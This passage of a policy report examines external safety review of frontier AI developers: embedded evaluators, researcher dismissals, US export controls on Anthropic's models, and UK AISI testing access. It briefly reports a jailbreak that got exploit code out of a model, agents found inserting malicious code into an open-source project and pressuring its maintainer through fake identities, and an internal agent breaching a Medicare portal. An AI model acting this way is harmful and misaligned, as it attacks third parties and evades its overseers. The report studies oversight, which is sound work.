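Finally, the letter asks for reviewers to have the same access as a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's terms come closer to this than OpenAI's, but they fall short on model architecture, which the letter does not exempt.

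Apollo had itself made the same demand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants all the relevant data, logs and documents, including anything unflattering that a developer would rather hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, gives an example in the article. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need the training data to know whether the company had trained it for that test.

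Apollo and Transluce both accepted less access than this, although Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter eight weeks before his organisation announced its pilot. The two organisations may have judged that limited access was better than none, and Apollo calls its pilot a first step. Limited access is also to be expected when the company can choose its reviewers and they cannot require it to admit them.

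### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics compared the November terms with what Altman had said in September. Von Arx described the assessors' access as very narrow and said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what reviewers have missed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company had the final say on much of the investigation. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

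OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

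The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The lack of standards may explain why OpenAI began with a pilot, but Anthropic faced the same problem and had offered METR much more a month earlier.

OpenAI's scheme still improves on what came before. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Under the current scheme, Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, and Transluce can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report which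 access requests OpenAI refused, and it intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

### The dismissed researchers

Between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute was partly about how employees may talk to outside reviewers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

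Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with that person. A week later, the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

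OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published the details.

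The researchers deny wrongdoing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that he had never shared OpenAI's intellectual property and that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. None of the three received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

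The public evidence does not settle the matter. People use disappearing messages to conceal leaks, but also as an ordinary precaution, and the messages may be gone. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect, it could have frightened other employees out of helping reviewers. The three warned of this in a letter to the company's safety leadership and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Apollo's terms now include a list of approved employees, which gives the staff on it a safe way to talk, but others have reason to hesitate.

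### What the Accord adds

When the six companies signed the White House Accord, the Associated Press described it as voluntary and reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

On their own, these commitments are modest. A company could arguably meet them by asking one organisation of its choice to examine one set of safeguards. Neither description includes a promise of employee-like access or publication. OpenAI linked its November scheme to the Accord, a link Mowshowitz finds plausible. He also notes that OpenAI did so without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and fears that the company is retreating from that promise.

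Although the Accord is voluntary, the companies' public statements are still subject to some legal limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has acted against companies that broke promises they had made voluntarily. For example, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained a binding order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

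A case based on the Accord would be difficult. OpenAI has brought in four organisations, so the FTC would struggle to show that it had broken a pledge to accept independent assessment. Altman's promise of employee-like access is more specific. OpenAI has not provided that access, but it could argue that it is still working towards doing so. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier for a bank that chose a supplier partly for its safety record than for someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

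Even a successful case might produce only an order about future conduct, with fines if OpenAI later broke it. The FTC may also be reluctant to bring a case because the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A foreign government could complain to the FTC but could not make it act.

State authorities may be more willing. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited about 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to want credible outside reviewers, whatever the Accord requires.

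### The first findings, and the other signatories

Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, so its findings will not appear in 2026. METR's work on Anthropic's pace of development is the best early indication of how free an invited reviewer can be. That work began before the embedded team arrived and is separate from the team's work. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing employees.

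METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the gain. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

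However, Anthropic removed enough material to limit how METR could present its more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. That is a real safety concern, but withholding the causes also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to the cuts.

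Several developers had taken part in a more limited exercise earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what METR could disclose.

Google, Meta and xAI have signed the Accord, so they have accepted outside assessment at least in principle. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites posts by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as signs of support for embedded evaluators. But these signatures and posts don't determine which evaluators the companies would let in or what those evaluators could see.

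### How international these reviews are

Most of the reviewers are American. METR is based in Berkeley, California, near both companies, and Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio are also American. The exceptions are Faculty, which was founded in London, and Apollo, which Longterm Wiki describes as London-based. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have chosen them for their expertise, whereas the IAEA deliberately recruits foreigners.

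The terms described above give no government, foreign or American, a part in choosing the reviewers, setting the scope or receiving the full report, although the US government tests models under separate agreements. Apollo is based in Britain but does not represent the United Kingdom, and British officials will presumably read the same redacted reports as everyone else.

For a country in Australia's position, the terms of a review matter more than the reviewers' nationality. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo will examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use, which is closer to what Australia would want to know. But its access covers only the models and periods agreed with OpenAI, and Australia has no say in whether those periods include June 2026.

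## The home government: United States testing agreements and the June 2026 export order

A developer's invitation may not be enough to let foreign reviewers in. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to its two newest models without a licence. If an international team had been working at the company that week, its foreign members would have had to stop using those models, even if Anthropic wanted them to continue.

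The ban was unusual. The federal government normally asks developers for access to their models and lets them decide.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the safety institute that the Biden administration created in 2023. It tests models under agreements with their developers. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

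CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of its publication, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

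The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* described the May agreements as a policy shift. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office. His administration changed its position after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly.

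The agreements cover models, not the companies that make them. Nothing in NIST's description would entitle CAISI to read a developer's incident logs or internal emails, the kinds of records that held the evidence about the Medicare breach.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that called for a broader voluntary arrangement. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. That release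 could come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But it also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

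### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

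Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past them. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what this meant. David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort".

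Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back on the market.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

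The June 2026 order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that imposes a new licence requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can impose the requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. This letter's breadth was unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

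Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter referred to this risk.

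Yet the restriction applied to every nationality. A "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A Canadian engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa would count. Anthropic would also have needed a licence to let Britain's AI Security Institute keep testing Fable.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

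Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The change also made Fable refuse more harmless coding work. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

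On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, his second. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable did not change. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable was back online for users worldwide on 1 July.

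By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government tests. It had also promised to report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) promptly. Anthropic says some of this continued existing work. But it made these promises while officials were deciding whether its newest products could return to the market, and few sponsors could expect to have that much leverage.

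### The August framework and what "voluntary" means

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the framework the June order called for. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together the framework's terms from other reports and people familiar with the process in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

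The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

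One reported term goes beyond testing and would limit the access of the developer's own employees to a model while the government reviews it in a secure environment. This would affect internal use, which is where the Medicare breach began. But a limit lasting up to 30 days before release would do little about an agent that a company had already been running internally for months.

No law requires developers to take part. In return for access, the June order offers them confidentiality, protection for intellectual property, a role in choosing the trusted partners and, "as appropriate", the results of the government's assessments. The order creates no enforceable rights, so developers cannot hold the government to these terms. Cooperation also does not protect a company from export controls. Anthropic came under them even though it had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

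The more valuable reward is probably a release without government interference. In late June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI described this as the best route to a wider release within weeks but complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

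Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary route. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That description has some merit, because a developer can decline but then has to consider the risk of receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

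### When a review becomes an export

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as a foreign reviewer in California, counts as exporting it to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. "Technology" includes intangible information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an engineer's explanation of how to train a model could qualify.

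An export needs a licence only if some control applies to the item, the destination or the recipient. Most foreign reviewers of an American developer probably face no such control at present. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. The restrictions on military intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries remain, and the Commerce Department can still send another letter that takes effect immediately.

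Lawyers disagree about how much such a letter can cover. Rozenshtein considers that export law applies most clearly to model weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to them is probably a release of technology. But a reviewer who only sends prompts to a model does not get access to its weights.

Sending prompts is probably not an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. When it revised its rules in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so. BIS has since issued a rule on remote access, but describes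 it as covering advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026).

The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this argument weak because the deemed export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

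Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answers might themselves be technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something already subject to export controls, such as software for cyberattacks. The June letter did not rely on this theory, but the theory could cause trouble for reviewers, because someone testing whether a model can write attack code is trying to obtain such answers.

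Mayer Brown identifies a more basic gap in the letter, which treated the models as controlled technology without identifying the items that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. *Harvard Law Review* considers this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, and the defence would be stronger for an open-weight model.

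No court has settled these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the company dropped the case after international access returned.

The table applies these rules to requests an international team might make while an order like the June one is in force. The last two rows are inferences from the definition of "technology", which nobody has tested on a safety review.

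| What the developer shows a foreign reviewer | Would it count as an export? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably |
| Source code used to build or train the model | Yes, if the order covers it |
| The model's answers to prompts | Disputed; the Commerce Department treated access as an export in June |
| Incident logs and interviews with engineers | Only where they reveal technical information that the order covers |
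| Safety policies and records of who approved a release | Probably not |

A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to take risks on the disputed cases, so its lawyers would probably block foreign reviewers from all access to a controlled model, including indirect access. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees or contractors could trigger a deemed export by using a company system that passes their requests to such a model. Any foreign member of METR's team at Anthropic would need to know which model each internal tool used.

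Peer reviewers would lose less than model testers, but they would still have a problem if the engineers they hoped to observe were foreigners who had also lost access to the model.

The developer could apply for a licence to show the model to a foreign reviewer, but getting permission may take longer than imposing the ban did. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but none of them had to approve Lutnick's letter.

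### State audit laws

US states are starting to require safety measures that the federal government only encourages. Illinois will require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers from 2028. California adopted laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Other state laws require developers to publish safety plans or report critical incidents.

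A developer subject to the Illinois law cannot refuse an audit the way it can refuse METR or Apollo, but it may still be able to pick an auditor it likes. California's process could limit this problem if it excludes auditors who are incompetent or too close to the companies they examine, though the state would have to decide what counts as too close.

It is unclear whether a foreign auditor could qualify in either state. In California, the answer will depend largely on the conditions for validation. A London-based organisation such as Apollo could qualify if auditors have to show only competence and independence, but not if they must be based in the United States. A foreign firm could perhaps set up an American subsidiary. The subsidiary would not be a foreign person under the export rules, but any British or Canadian employees without US permanent residence would be.

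No state can waive a federal export control. If an Illinois audit fell due while an order like the June one was in force, the developer might have to hire an audit team made up only of Americans or ask the Commerce Department for a licence. Leaving the controlled model out of the audit would be easier, but that model would probably need examining most.

### The US government as sponsor

The federal government has a stronger legal hold over American developers than any other possible sponsor does. One letter from it made Anthropic withdraw a product that, by the company's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The government also controls visas and, through CAISI, has tested models from all the leading American developers except Meta.

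Export law does let the Commerce Department keep foreigners away from a model, but the department cannot use it to order a developer to open its incident logs or answer questions from an international team. To get that kind of access, the government would have to bargain for it or ask Congress for new powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, would provide for independent third-party evaluation. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, wants a civilian agency, whose work the public can question, to oversee frontier AI.

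Secrecy would be a serious obstacle to a federal review with foreign members. The NSA's tests are classified, the August framework is unpublished, and some of CAISI's work can take place in settings most foreigners could not enter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. A foreign government trying to learn how well American developers were following the rules would have the same complaint.

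The administration also sees AI as a contest America should win. The June order names "global AI dominance" as an aim, and Lutnick said the work on Fable's return would strengthen American leadership in AI. Officials who think this way will worry about what a foreign reviewer might learn and take home. The same concern may explain a request that US agencies test new models before Britain does.

The administration has also shown little interest in detailed oversight of any kind. In the White House Accord, it endorsed what Trump called "self-policing" by the companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models and resorts to blunt measures when a problem appears.

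Developers might also doubt the government's impartiality. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the company was still contesting the label in court when the export letter arrived. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The order may have been a sincere response to a security scare, but Anthropic had reason to question the government's motives, and would have the same reason if the government proposed a review.

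Even so, the government has a commercial motive to let foreign reviewers in. BIS says it wants to promote the use of American technology worldwide, and the June shutdown showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight. Buyers abroad might find a safety report more convincing if experts from their own countries helped write it.

The government could permit such a review without sponsoring it, by issuing in advance a list, like the one attached to the 26 June letter, of organisations whose foreign staff may see a controlled model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the June list at any time, so a review lasting months would need a firmer promise.

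## A foreign safety institute: the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American frontier models before their release, although no law entitles it to do so. For most of its existence, it seemed to need only the developers' agreement. But in September 2026, Anthropic launched a model without giving it to AISI, and the White House reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the British did.

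### What AISI offers the companies

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three companies it now tests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". In November 2023 he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

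Developers give their models to AISI before release under voluntary agreements. The full terms do not appear to be public, though companies and officials have described parts of them. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also gets versions that customers cannot buy, including two models it tested in the summer, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). Google DeepMind has a separate research agreement with the institute. None of these descriptions mentions a right to read incident logs or interview the people who approve a release.

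In return, a developer gets the attention of specialists it might have trouble hiring. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the companies do. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, AISI has eight times the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

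The institute can also draw on classified knowledge. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its work with the national security community. Officials who study hostile states' cyberattacks or weapons programmes can recognise danger in a model's answer that the company's own staff might think harmless.

AISI's tests also give a company some credibility, though not always with the US government. Anthropic cited the tests in June to defend Fable 5's safeguards, but the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway.

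A developer that refuses AISI would lose these benefits but would face no British penalty, and perhaps no bad publicity, since the public might not hear of the refusal. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are being tested. This discretion probably reassures developers.

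### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

Early in 2026, the arrangement seemed to work well. In April, AISI published results from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the original version of Mythos. The model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI also received Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US export order that month then temporarily barred foreigners from both models.

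By early August the institute was reporting that, during routine testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had found agents trying to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. The agents also created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. AISI published these findings even though it depended on both companies for access to their next models.

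Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that, according to the Cabinet Office, AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

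### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British

In a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic's announcement also limited it to "a set of U.S. organizations". The company had therefore excluded everyone abroad, including the European Union's cybersecurity agency, rather than singling out Britain.

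Parliament had trouble getting information from AISI itself. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The evidence, set out in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), comes from unnamed sources. A senior US official defended the request to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.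 The account is probably right, since officials of both governments supported it.

It is much less certain that Washington was behind the Mythos 5.1 decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this as fact, but Anthropic has not explained its decision. The best evidence is the company's announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to offer the model to more partners at home and abroad. The senior official also said that testing first had been US policy "with every new frontier model".

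AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra at about the same time seems to contradict that, but the request reportedly concerned the order of testing, so US agencies could have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before the launch. Anthropic may also have acted without instructions, keeping its next product in the United States as a precaution after losing its two newest to an export order in June. Irritation at AISI's August findings is a weaker explanation, because those findings also embarrassed OpenAI, which still supplied Astra.

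The US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable, because the models can find ways to break into computers. But a short head start would be enough to address it, and British testers might find weaknesses the Americans had missed.

British officials feared that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, thought the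 decision set a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart.

The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. There is no sign that this influenced Anthropic or the White House. But if a sponsor has no legal right to a model, the developer's home government could demand unrelated concessions in exchange for access.

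### Access restored in October

The Telegraph reported in October that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

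Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode suggests that a foreign institute needs the consent of the developer's home government as well as the developer's. That government can block a review without a formal ban by asking the company to wait, since the company knows that an export order could follow. Even a rule that only gives US agencies first access could keep AISI from testing a model before release. The August framework reportedly gives those agencies up to 30 days with a model before release, and a developer in a hurry to launch may not want to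 add a week or two for AISI.

### Whether Britain will create a legal right

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not act quickly once in government. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a minister, asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

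Pressure on that position grew on 18 November 2026, when Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

The committee wants a separate regulator, not AISI, to enforce the new law. The regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit a model's release. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, AISI would supply technical evidence and ministers would decide what risks society should accept. Separating AISI from the regulator might preserve some of the trust between AISI and developers. But developers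 may be less open with testers whose results could lead the regulator to stop a launch.

These powers would cover more than the model itself. The committee identified gaps that include controls on training and internal use, the reporting of incidents and near misses, and whistleblower protection. It had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. A regulator would need internal records to check those judgements, and AISI's agreements are not known to provide such records.

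The government has not accepted the proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He had a letter from AISI saying there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He still relied on cooperation, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, as the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) describes. The bill he promised to pass concerns the cyber defences of essential services and data centres, and the government's description of it mentions no right for AISI to test models.

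A law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain and a rule requiring tests before a British launch would not have applied. Parliament could instead impose duties on any developer with an office in the country. This would work best with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, although its parent company is American. Anthropic and OpenAI also have London offices, but their most important records are in California. If a US export order forbade them to share a model and a British regulator demanded it, they would probably obey the US government and accept the British fine.

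### Testing without an invitation

AISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's invitation. It can download the model, run it on its own computers and repeat an experiment as often as it likes. It can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, which gives it some of the access that the developer of a closed model would have to grant. The developer of an open-weight model cannot set a deadline, choose the testers or ask for redactions.

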